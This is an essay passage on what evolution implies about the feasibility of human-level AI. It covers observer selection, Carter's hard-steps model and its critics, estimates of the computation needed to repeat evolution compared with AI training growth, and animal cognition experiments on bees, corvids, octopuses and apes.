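The 50% figure depends on the number of planets. With only a thousand planets, the hard hypothesis would give about a 1% chance that any civilisation existed. The existence of even one would then favour the easy hypothesis by about 100 to 1, even under self-sampling. The selection effect completely hides how hard it is for intelligence to evolve only if the universe is large enough to contain observers under either hypothesis. It may well be, since many cosmologists think the universe may be infinite.

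Self-indication supports the evolutionary argument almost regardless of the biology. Shulman and Bostrom consider a hypothesis on which intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Even if all the other evidence favoured that hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of self-indication would still be nearly certain that it was false. Self-indication also implies, more strangely, that anyone who gives the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one. Some philosophers accept this, but a conclusion about biology is a poor basis for a forecast if no biological evidence could overturn it.

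Self-sampling lets us learn more from evolutionary history, because observers could exist without some of the traits they find around them. Bats navigate by echolocation, for example, but people would exist even if bats did not. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on all planets like ours or on only 1% of them. Finding it on Earth then favours the first hypothesis by 100 to 1, with no selection effect to correct for. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for features of the evolutionary record that human existence did not guarantee.

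None of this affects the claim that human-level intelligence is possible. Even if brains like ours arise on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, they exist and work here. Such rarity would discourage anyone hoping to find a design by blind search, but it would matter less to someone copying a brain, who can study a finished design.

### What evolved more than once

For humans to exist, our ancestors had to evolve learning, memory and the use of objects, however improbable that was. Octopuses and crows also have these abilities through convergent evolution, the separate evolution of similar traits in distantly related lineages. Our existence did not require octopuses and crows to evolve them, so these cases are evidence of how easily such traits arise.

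Shulman and Bostrom put the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and with elephants about 100 million. All three lines later produced animals that learn flexibly and use tools.

If the development from worm to crow-like abilities had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening on a planet like Earth, observers would still find it in their own ancestry. But they would have only about one chance in a million of also finding it in another line, and about one in a trillion of finding it in two others. Since we find it in several lines, probably no step in that development is so improbable.

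This reasoning assumes that the lines are independent, but they are only partly so. All of them inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and they may have inherited other advantages too. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lines, yet all of them use opsins, a family of light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. The worm may likewise have had some inconspicuous feature that later made large brains possible, and that feature may have taken extraordinary luck to evolve. If so, all its descendants benefited from the same lucky event, and we can't estimate the odds of that event by counting descendants.

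The abilities also have to come from a brain design that evolution could have extended to human level. An octopus may behave cleverly without having such a design. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat people at chess using methods that do not carry over to other tasks.

Shulman's slides list three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to reach from the worm, the worm's nervous system may itself have arisen by luck, or there may be a very improbable step between clever animals and people. Evidence from convergent evolution cannot rule out the third, because no other lineage has reached the human level. The lack of a second case doesn't show that the step was improbable, either. The first species to develop technology tends to take over the available territory and resources, and humans may have helped drive their closest relatives to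 extinction. That would explain why no rival has appeared since, but not why none appeared in the hundreds of millions of years when there were clever animals and no humans to stop them.

### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter drew a pessimistic conclusion from this lateness in 1983. He noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth and the time the Earth can support life are of the same order, a few billion years. Biology and the lifetime of the Sun have no obvious connection, so he asked what the match implied about how long intelligence would take to evolve on an average planet that stayed habitable indefinitely.

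Carter favored the view that intelligent observers usually take far longer to evolve than planets last. If they usually evolved in much less time than planets last, observers should mostly find themselves on young planets, but the Earth is 4.5 billion years old. If they usually took about as long as planets last, two unrelated timescales would have to match by coincidence. On Carter's view, most planets never produce observers, and those that do tend to produce them late.

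He supposed that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps. A hard step, as Carter later defined it in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), is an essential step that is against the odds within the time allowed. Suppose there are n of them, which must happen in order, and that step i has a small constant probability λᵢ per year once the step before it is complete. The probability that all of them have happened by time t is then approximately

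P(t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ / n!

Now consider only the planets where all the steps happen within the habitable lifetime T. Dividing P(t) by P(T) gives the share of these planets that finish by time t, which is (t/T)ⁿ. The λs cancel. On successful planets, the timing depends on how many hard steps there are but not on how hard they are. The steps also tend to be evenly spaced, with step m arriving on average at

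mT / (n + 1)

and a gap of similar length between the last step and the end of habitability.

The economist Robin Hanson explains this with an analogy to lock picking. Several people each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take far longer than an hour. But the successful pickers spent about the same time on each of these hard locks, because anyone who spent much longer on one ran out of time. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would have taken them only about a quarter of an hour.

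Shulman and Bostrom assume that the Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which means humans appeared about 80% of the way through its habitable period. The formula matches this best with four hard steps, since 4/5 is 80%. They treat seven as roughly the most that the timing allows, but the timing doesn't rule out more. With seven, 21% (0.8⁷) of successful planets would have finished as early as ours, and it takes about twenty steps to bring that figure down to 1%. Estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable also vary. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) notes that a longer future implies fewer hard steps, but that even one could be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

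The model is more informative about when the hard steps could have occurred. If the arrival of humans completed the last hard step, the earlier ones should be scattered at random over the 4.4 billion years before it. With seven steps in total, the chance that any of the other six fell within the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees is about 0.8%. For the roughly 85 million years since the first primates, it is about 11%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that at most one hard step separates us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

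One hard step could be enough. Carter's first list had two, the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain. But the timing counts against the idea that this breakthrough could have happened only in apes. Brooks dates the immediate predecessors of the great apes to 18 million years ago. With four hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance that a given one takes 18 million years or less is a little over 1%. A breakthrough that could have happened in many kinds of animal, over a much longer period, fits the model better.

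The method also misses some kinds of bad luck. Suppose that nervous systems evolve easily, but that most designs are dead ends and whichever comes first shuts out the rest. Few planets would then produce intelligence, but on those few the timing of its evolution would be ordinary. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this gap. The gap matters for AI because the difficulty would lie in choosing the right basic design, which engineers also have to do.

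### Was the delay luck or oxygen?

Carter had dismissed the possibility that intelligence evolves easily but was delayed, because he could think of no reason for the delay. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose one in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. For most of its history, they argue, the Earth was unsuitable for complex life, and it became suitable for humans even later. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53–59% of today's level of oxygen. The air has reliably contained that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the Earth's history. Before that, nothing like a human could have lived here, however easily intelligence evolves.

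Mills and colleagues examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. They accept that these are fairly evenly spaced, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years. This is close to the 0.92 billion years that the formula gives for five steps in 5.5 billion years. However, some advocates of hard steps use even spacing to choose candidates, which makes the fit less impressive.

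The other reason for calling these steps hard is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. The first lineage to make a step may have left no room for later ones, or changed the planet so that the step could not happen again. Or several lineages may have made the step, and all but one died out. They cite an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, whose ancestors took in photosynthetic bacteria about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants and long after them. Biologists know of only three such species. If these had lived a billion years ago and then died out, nobody could tell from fossils that this step had happened twice.

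Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative is plausible for the early candidate steps but leaves a gap at the last one, human intelligence, which matters most for AI. Oxygen levels explain why humans did not appear a billion years ago, but not why no earlier species developed technology during the 400 million years when there was enough oxygen. To explain this, they suggest that human abilities differ from those of other animals only in degree, and that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives. Neanderthals are weak evidence that it evolved more than once, because they shared a large-brained ancestor with us and so are not an independent case.

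In a defence of the model, Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, incorporates the delays. He adds periods after each step when the next cannot happen because the planet is still changing. If these total Δ, the last step arrives on average at

(nT + Δ) / (n + 1)

If the Earth is habitable for 5.7 billion years and delays take up 1.5 billion of them, the expected time to complete two hard steps is 4.3 billion years, and three steps take 4.65 billion. Humans appeared after about 4.56 billion years, so two or three steps fit best. The original formula, which leaves out the delays, gives four. Watson's choices for the hard steps are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, and the combination of traits that separates people from other animals. He includes the last because he sees no fundamental reason why a species with technology could not have arisen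 at any time in the past 500 million years.

Observations of distant planets could help decide between the two accounts. If there are no hard steps, many old planets with life should have oxygen in their atmospheres. Watson expects almost none to have it, and suggests looking for oxygen together with methane, since each can arise without life but the two do not last long together. The results would be evidence about whether photosynthesis was a hard step, but not about the step from apes to humans.

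For AI, it matters which evolutionary steps were hard as well as how many there were. Engineers already have computers, so they do not need to repeat steps such as the origin of cells or the buildup of oxygen in the atmosphere. If the hard steps all came before brains, brains may have been fairly easy to extend. Shulman infers that human-level AI might in that case arrive with little warning after mouse-level or chimpanzee-level AI. This would hold only for machines whose design could be extended as brains were, and it does not imply that engineers must build mouse-level AI first.

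### The cost of repeating evolution

The second version of the argument does not depend on how clever engineers are. A genetic algorithm copies a population of programs with random changes, tests them and keeps the best. If evolution needed no extraordinary luck, a large enough genetic algorithm should eventually produce human-level intelligence, as evolution did. The difficulty is the amount of computing this would take.

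Shulman and Bostrom estimate it by asking what it would cost to simulate every nervous system that has ever existed. They assume 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, about as many as a fruit fly has. That makes 10²⁴ neurons alive at any time, which they raise to 10²⁵ to cover all other animals. The cost of simulating one neuron for one second depends on the detail:

| Model of the neuron | Operations per second |
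|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1–10 |
| Simple single neuron | 1,000 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 1–10 billion |

They then compress a billion years of evolution into one year of computing, which multiplies the required speed by 10⁹. The most detailed model gives 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ operations per second, the top of their published range. They put the bottom at 10³¹, but the least demanding model they list gives 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴, so the published figure seems to be a thousand times too small. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so at these speeds the published range comes to about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total. Correcting the lower end raises it to 3 × 10⁴¹.

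Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on when AI might transform the world economy. One of her benchmarks, the "evolution anchor", is the computation done by all animals over evolutionary history, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. For 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years, this is about one operation per neuron every three seconds, which is near the corrected lower end of the earlier range. Ahuja and Schmidt reworked the anchor in 2023 and got an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations. The estimates differ widely mainly because nobody knows how much computation a neuron does.

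The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* cited that figure in September 2025, and Epoch AI still listed the run as the largest known in July 2026. Developers often keep such numbers secret, so there may have been larger runs.

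Cotra's 10⁴¹ is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the gap would close in

log(2 × 10¹⁴) / log 5 ≈ 20.5 years,

or in the mid-2040s. Growth of fourfold or sixfold a year, the ends of Epoch AI's margin of error, gives 24 or 18 years. The other estimates give the following:

| Estimate | Total operations | Years at fivefold growth |
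|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, published low end | 3 × 10³⁸ | 17 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bound | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 19 |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected low end | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 21 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 35 |

An undisclosed run ten times larger than Grok 4's would take only about 1.4 years off each of these. The growth rate matters much more. Developers have achieved fivefold growth partly by spending more and training for longer, and neither spending nor training time can keep increasing indefinitely. Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that training compute may grow more slowly after 2027. Shulman and Bostrom assumed only that ordinary computers would become ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that pace, closing the gap to Cotra's figure would take about 96 years.

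These dates assume that someone repeats evolution. Human-level AI could come earlier, because evolution was a very wasteful way of producing human-level intelligence. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it drove other changes, such as those in parasites and the immune systems that fight them. Mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. An engineer could select directly for reasoning and use tests of steadily increasing difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which.

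Developing human-level intelligence takes far less computation once a design exists, as human childhood shows. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common though uncertain estimate, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first thirty years. That is about 1/500 of the computation used to train Grok 4. A child needs so little because evolution has already designed its brain. An engineer might get some of the same benefit by copying features of the brain or by training a system on what people have written.

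The evolutionary figure is not a safe maximum either. It covers animals' nervous systems but not their bodies and surroundings, and simulating those in detail could take far more computation than simulating the neurons. It also covers only one Earth. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets with life, a faithful rerun would have to simulate about a million Earths to expect a success, raising Cotra's 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷. The Cold Takes blog post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* agrees with most of the criticisms of estimates like Cotra's but defends them as limits on when AI could arrive. For the evolution anchor, that defence works only if evolution on Earth was not exceptionally lucky and an artificial environment that takes little computation would be enough.

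## What experiments on animals show about intermediate levels

Experiments can test whether animal minds come in levels, including a mouse level that AI engineers could aim for. If they do, researchers should be able to order mental abilities so that any species with a later ability also has all the earlier ones. No such order is possible if a crow passes one test that a dog fails but fails another that the dog passes.

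### Inferring abilities from behaviour

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that people tensed slightly while Hans tapped and relaxed when he reached the right number, and that Hans took this as his cue to stop. In one set of tests with number cards, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and 8% when the questioner did not. To prevent such cues, researchers now use experimenters who do not know the answer, or keep the experimenters out of the animal's sight.

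An animal may also solve a problem in a simpler way than the experimenter supposes. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain what it did. In practice, researchers first try to explain a success by association, in which an animal repeats whatever was rewarded before. One weakness of the canon is that it assumes a scale of faculties from low to high, which is in question here. Another is that the simplest explanation of one animal's behaviour may not be the simplest overall. When a chimpanzee and a child do the same thing, one mechanism inherited from a common ancestor may be a simpler explanation than two separate mechanisms. The canon is most useful as advice to look for an experiment in which the higher and lower faculties would produce different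 behaviour.

An animal's failure on a test is as easy to misinterpret as its success. *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) discusses a test in which an animal must get food out of a clear tube without losing it in a trap. Great apes mostly failed when they had to push the food out with a stick. They did much better when they could pull it, and all of them passed when they needed no tool. In a control version, the trap was upside down and could catch nothing. Some animals still avoided it, but so did adult humans, so avoiding it does not show that an animal fails to understand traps. A failed test therefore shows that an animal lacks an ability only if other explanations, such as clumsiness, fear or boredom, are unlikely.

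### What bees can do with a million neurons

A bumblebee has roughly a million neurons and a person about 86 billion. Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017), in *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, taught bees that a small ball belonged at a particular spot, then moved the ball away. A bee had to bring it back to get sugar water. Some bees first watched a real or model bee do this, others saw the ball dragged by a hidden magnet, and a third group saw no demonstration. According to *How smart is a bumblebee?* in The Christian Science Monitor, all the bees that had watched another bee succeeded, compared with about eight in ten after the magnet and three in ten without any demonstration.

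The bees also did more than copy. The demonstrators had learned to move the farthest of three balls because the nearer two were fixed in place. When all three could move, most observers took the nearest, even if it was a different colour. They seem to have learned where a ball had to end up, not just a sequence of movements. A simpler explanation is that they headed for the target and pushed the first ball they met. The movement may not have been new to them either. In Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*, the bee researcher Dave Goulson pointed out that bumblebees already drag nest material while walking backwards.

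*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder task. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab to uncover sugar solution. Three colonies had access to these boxes without a demonstrator, two for 36 hours each and one for 72, and no bee opened one. Even the demonstrators did not learn the first step until the researchers put a temporary reward under the blue tab. Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator for up to 13 hours each, and five of them learned to open the box, although they had never received a reward for the first step.

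The researchers offer a fairly simple explanation. Some demonstrators made two separate pushes, while others squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. All five learners came from the ten bees paired with a squeezing demonstrator. An observer following closely behind made the same movement and reached the sugar immediately afterward, so it could have learned by associating the movement with the sugar. The sample is too small to be sure that technique mattered. If it made no difference, all five learners would still come from those ten pairs about 8% of the time. But if the explanation is right, the bees learned a single action and did not have to understand why the blue tab mattered.

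In *Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees*, Bhambore, Loukola and colleagues (2026) put an artificial flower on the ceiling of a chamber too low for flying and too high for a bee to reach on foot. To reach it, bees already familiar with the flower and a ball had to roll the ball underneath and climb on it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly*, nearly 75% did so, and 16 of 22 succeeded when a wall hid the flower from where the ball started. A bee that cannot see the flower cannot just keep making whatever movement brings the ball closer to it, so this is better evidence of a goal than the earlier work. However, the training was partly related to the task, since some of the bees had already moved a ball to get a reward. The researchers have not yet tested whether bees can tell a useful object from a useless one.

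These experiments show that a very small brain can support some flexible, goal-directed behaviour, though not that bees and apes solve problems in the same way. Giurfa (2012) argued in *Social Learning in Insects* that the important question is how insects achieve such feats. Still, insect-level AI, even if planned as a modest first stage, would probably have to include more than reflexes.

### Crows, jays, ravens and octopuses

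New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild, but they do not drop stones into water there. Jelbert and colleagues caught six of them, trained them to drop stones down a tube, and gave them six tasks in which they had to raise the water level to reach floating meat. The crows preferred a tube of water to one of sand, sinking objects to floating ones, solid objects to hollow ones, and a tube with a high water level to one with a low level. They did not prefer a narrow tube to a wide one, although each object raised the water four times as far in the narrow tube. They also failed when a hidden pipe connected the tube holding the meat to only one of two other tubes, so that dropping a stone into the connected tube raised the water under the meat.

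Results like the crows' failure with the wide tube are hard to interpret. The crows had twelve blocks and needed about two to reach the meat in the narrow tube and six to nine in the wide one, so a patient crow could get the meat either way and had little reason to care about width. A few months later, Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014), in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, changed the apparatus, and crows passed both kinds of task.

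The successes are also open to dispute. Crows do not usually choose correctly on the first trial, and they can see each useful stone bring the meat closer, so they could be learning by trial and error. They may also prefer some objects from the start. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* found that such preferences affected crows' choices but not children's. But crows and jays learn more easily when the rewarded choice makes physical sense than when it is arbitrary, which trial and error alone would not predict. In *Investigating animal cognition with the Aesop's Fable paradigm*, Jelbert, Taylor and Gray (2015) draw the more limited conclusion that the birds learn readily from causal information.

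Scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, hide food and come back for it. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson (1998) let them hide peanuts in one place and wax worms, which they prefer, in another. The worms were still fresh after 4 hours but had rotted after 124. Jays that had learned this looked for worms after the short delay and for peanuts after the long one, even when the researchers had removed all the food to rule out smell. Jays that had only ever found fresh worms kept looking for worms after the long delay. The birds therefore remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. They need not have relived the event as people do, since a jay could judge a memory's age by how much it had faded. Scrub jays did not, however, reproduce the crows' success with water, according to *Western scrub-jays do not appear to attend to functionality*.

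Ravens may be able to plan for the future. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens that a particular stone opened a box containing food. They took the box away, offered the stone among other objects, and brought the box back 15 minutes or 17 hours later. The ravens usually picked the stone and kept it. Critics replied that the stone had brought them food before, so a raven might want it without thinking about the future. In 2018, Johan Lind showed that a computer model that learned only by association made similar choices. A better test would offer a raven two objects with the same history of reward, only one of which would be useful later.

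The octopus is much more distantly related to us, and more than half of its roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms. Jonas Richter and colleagues (2016) trained seven octopuses to open an L-shaped container of food, then made them bring the container through a tight hole in a partition. This took pulling and pushing, and the right combination changed when the researchers turned the container or made the partition opaque. All seven mastered every version, slowing down at each change and then recovering. This shows that octopuses adjust quickly, but not whether they understand the shape of the container or just keep trying different movements.

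### One set of tests for apes and children

Separate experiments cannot show whether one species is generally more intelligent than another. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. They chose that age because the children could talk but had had no schooling. Ten tasks were about the physical world and six were about other individuals. The children should have been ahead by about the same amount in both kinds of task if people simply have more general intelligence, but mainly in the social tasks if people have a special ability to learn from others.

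| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following a reward moved out of sight | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Using noise to find a reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **Social tasks, average** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
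| Understanding hints about a hidden reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Pointing out a reward to someone | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Seeing what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The averages fit the second prediction well, but both depend heavily on a few trials. The tie in the physical tasks is due in large part to the stick, which each child or ape had one chance to use. Without that trial, the children average about 73% and the chimpanzees 67%. Learning from a demonstration took only three trials but makes up a third of the social score. Leaving it out cuts the children's lead over the chimpanzees from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still a clear lead.

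The demonstrators were also human, which may have helped the children. Herrmann and colleagues respond that earlier studies using these social tasks found no sign that apes did better with their own species. They leave open the possibility that the special human ability is understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's minds. The children were better both at reading intentions and at working out hidden physical causes, such as a reward rattling inside a container.

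The stick task also shows why a score should not be read as a level. The chimpanzees were three times as successful as the children, but nobody concludes that chimpanzees are above humans in tool use. The children were two years old and still developing, whereas the chimpanzees, with an average age of ten, were much nearer to adulthood.

The same tasks show less clear differences between other animals. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable to those of the apes, whose brains are several times larger. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* adapted the tasks for ravens, which by four months of age did about as well as adult apes on most of them. Monkeys, ravens and apes may be close in these abilities, or the tasks may be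 too easy or too noisy to separate them.

Other comparisons reverse depending on the task. Chimpanzees and bonobos shared an ancestor only about 2 million years ago, but *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* found that chimpanzees did better on tasks involving tools and physical causes, while bonobos did better on tasks about what others see and want. According to Herrmann and colleagues, dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. These reversals would not occur if abilities formed a single ordered list. There may still be levels within one kind of ability, such as spatial memory or tool use.

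### Brain size and self-control

Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the first, food was always in the same place until the last trial, when the animal watched someone move it. In the second, an animal that had learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder had to do the same with a transparent one, without first reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. Absolute brain volume best predicted a species' score, while the size of its social group predicted little.

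Later work has weakened this apparent evidence that animals' abilities rise with brain size. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* (2025) reports that the link between brain size and score was significant in monkeys and apes but not in other mammals, and that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance on the first task. The second result is weak evidence of a difference between groups, because the test covered fourteen species of monkeys and apes but only three of birds and one of rodents. A real ability in birds or rodents could easily have gone undetected.

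Some small-brained birds do very well on the cylinder task, a test of motor self-regulation. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports this result for three species, although a raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that great tits, whose whole bodies weigh only about 18 grams, also did well.

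Neuron counts explain part of the puzzle. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found that birds pack neurons much more densely than mammals do. A raven has about 1.2 billion in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds roughly to our cortex, which is about as many as some monkeys have. But parrots also have many neurons there, and Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, found that four parrot species did much worse on the cylinder task than crows and ravens. This may reflect poor self-regulation in parrots or a problem with the task.

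Humans have about 16 billion neurons in the cortex, far more than any other primate, but long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion. Whales may have mental abilities that nobody knows how to test, but they have no mathematics or technology. The number of neurons probably limits what a brain can do, as memory limits a computer, without determining what it does.

The tasks may also measure less than the word "self-control" implies. *The comparative science of "self-control"* objects that MacLean and colleagues measured only one form of inhibition, so their results provide little evidence about how self-control evolved. Stopping a hand or beak for a moment differs from giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. An engineer could easily program a robot to go around a transparent wall without bringing it any closer to planning.

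### What apes know about others

Chimpanzees sometimes act as if they knew what others know. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes studies in which they directed information towards group members who lacked it, and others in which they looked in advance at the place where a person would wrongly expect to find something. They may instead have learned rules about behaviour, such as that people return to where they last saw an object, without any concept of belief.

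Researchers have recently tried to separate such explanations with experiments. Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye (2025) had three bonobos watch someone hide a treat under one of three cups. A second person, who would hand over the treat after finding it, either watched too or sat behind a barrier that blocked the view. The bonobos pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when this person had not seen where the treat went. They seem to have taken the person's ignorance into account. But a bonobo could also have learned from years among people that pointing helps after something has blocked a person's view. Results from three animals with such an unusual upbringing cannot show what bonobos in general can do.

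Krupenye and Amalia Bastos (2026) studied pretence in one bonobo, Kanzi, whom researchers had taught to communicate with symbols. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to empty one, and asked where the juice was. Kanzi chose the cup that still had pretend juice in it about two-thirds of the time, which is better than chance. When he could choose between real and pretend juice, he usually took the real juice, so he does not seem to have mistaken one for the other. In the first test, he could have chosen correctly without imagining any juice, by avoiding the cup that the experimenter had just tipped out. Even if he did imagine it, the result shows only that one ape with decades of human training could do so.

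The strongest recent study is Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues' work on how chimpanzees revise their beliefs (2025). Chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda got a clue about which of two boxes contained food, made a choice, and then got a clue pointing to the other box. Some clues were strong, such as a glimpse of the food, and others were weak, such as a rattle. The chimpanzees tended to change their minds when the second clue was stronger and to stick with their choice when it was weaker. So they weren't simply following the latest clue, but they might still have ranked sights above sounds in a fixed order. A further experiment tested this by showing them that an earlier clue was worthless, for example because a stone had made the rattle. They then gave that clue less weight, as would someone who understood why it had counted as evidence. Association could still explain this if the stone was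 just another cue, but the chimpanzees would need to have learned how each new cue changes the value of the others.

### A break or a difference of degree

Charles Darwin thought that the mental difference between humans and other animals was one of degree. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue that it is one of kind. They accept that animals learn relations they can perceive, such as that two shapes match, but they think only humans can reason about the roles things play in a relation, whatever those things look like. For example, a person can see that a key does for a lock what a tin-opener does for a tin, though the two tools look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues think that this ability underlies language, causal reasoning and the understanding of other minds.

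Experiments with pigeons show why they distrust apparent successes. Pigeons can learn to give one response to a display of 16 identical pictures and another to a display of 16 different ones, as if they understood "same" and "different". But they may only be responding to how varied the display is. A standard measure of variety is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the display taken up by each kind of picture. H is 0 for 16 identical pictures and 4 for 16 different ones. With only two pictures, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not, a much smaller contrast. Pigeons do get much worse as the number of pictures falls, whereas most people find two pictures as easy as sixteen. An understanding of sameness would not depend on the number of pictures.

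Bees again do better than a ladder of intelligence would suggest. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* reports that untrained bees attended more to how things were related than to what they looked like. *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees* reports that bees used relations flexibly in a kind of task where earlier work had found great apes less flexible, though the researchers could not control the wild bees' earlier experience. But animals can get the same results in different ways. *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic* reports that bees trained to choose by relative size switched, after long practice, to repeating a choice that had just been rewarded and abandoning one that had not. These findings don't refute Penn and colleagues, because the bees could perceive all these relations directly.

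The best counterexample is Sarah, a chimpanzee that had learned to use plastic symbols. In 1981 her trainers reported that she could complete analogies, including that a lock is to a key as a tin is to a tin-opener. Penn and colleagues reply that she could have solved at least some of her problems by counting matching features. Most chimpanzees have never shown anything similar, so Sarah is weak evidence about her species, but one genuine success would show that a non-human brain can reason by analogy.

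The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a difference of degree in a mechanism can produce a difference in kind in performance. Suppose an animal can keep one relation in mind at a time and a person can keep two. Comparing relations requires keeping two in mind, so only the person can do it, even though the difference in capacity is small. The experiments show a large gap between what humans and other animals achieve, but they don't show how large a change to the brain produced it.

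### How much of the gap is culture

Shared culture may explain much of the gap, even if individual minds do not differ greatly. Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, compares human culture to a ratchet. People copy an invention accurately enough to preserve it, somebody improves it, and the next generation starts from the improved version. After many generations, people have something that nobody could have invented alone. On this view, the most important thing a human child inherits is skill in learning from other people. Herrmann and colleagues say that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of the abilities that set humans apart.

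The anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates this with the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861. Aboriginal people lived well in the same place, partly on a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate nardoo too, but it is poisonous unless prepared correctly, and they did not know how to do that. Their human brains were little help without the knowledge that Aboriginal people had built up over generations.

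Henrich (2004) also made a mathematical model of the ratchet. In each generation, everyone in a group of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary by an amount β, so a few are better than the original. The skill of the best person then changes on average by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

per generation. It grows only if the group is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is five times β, the group needs about 83 people. If the skill is harder to copy and α is eight times β, it needs about 1,670. The same brains can therefore accumulate a skill in a large group and lose it in a small one. Anthropologists dispute whether group size really explains particular cases, such as the simple tools of Tasmania, but the model shows that the complexity of a people's technology is poor evidence of how clever each of them is.

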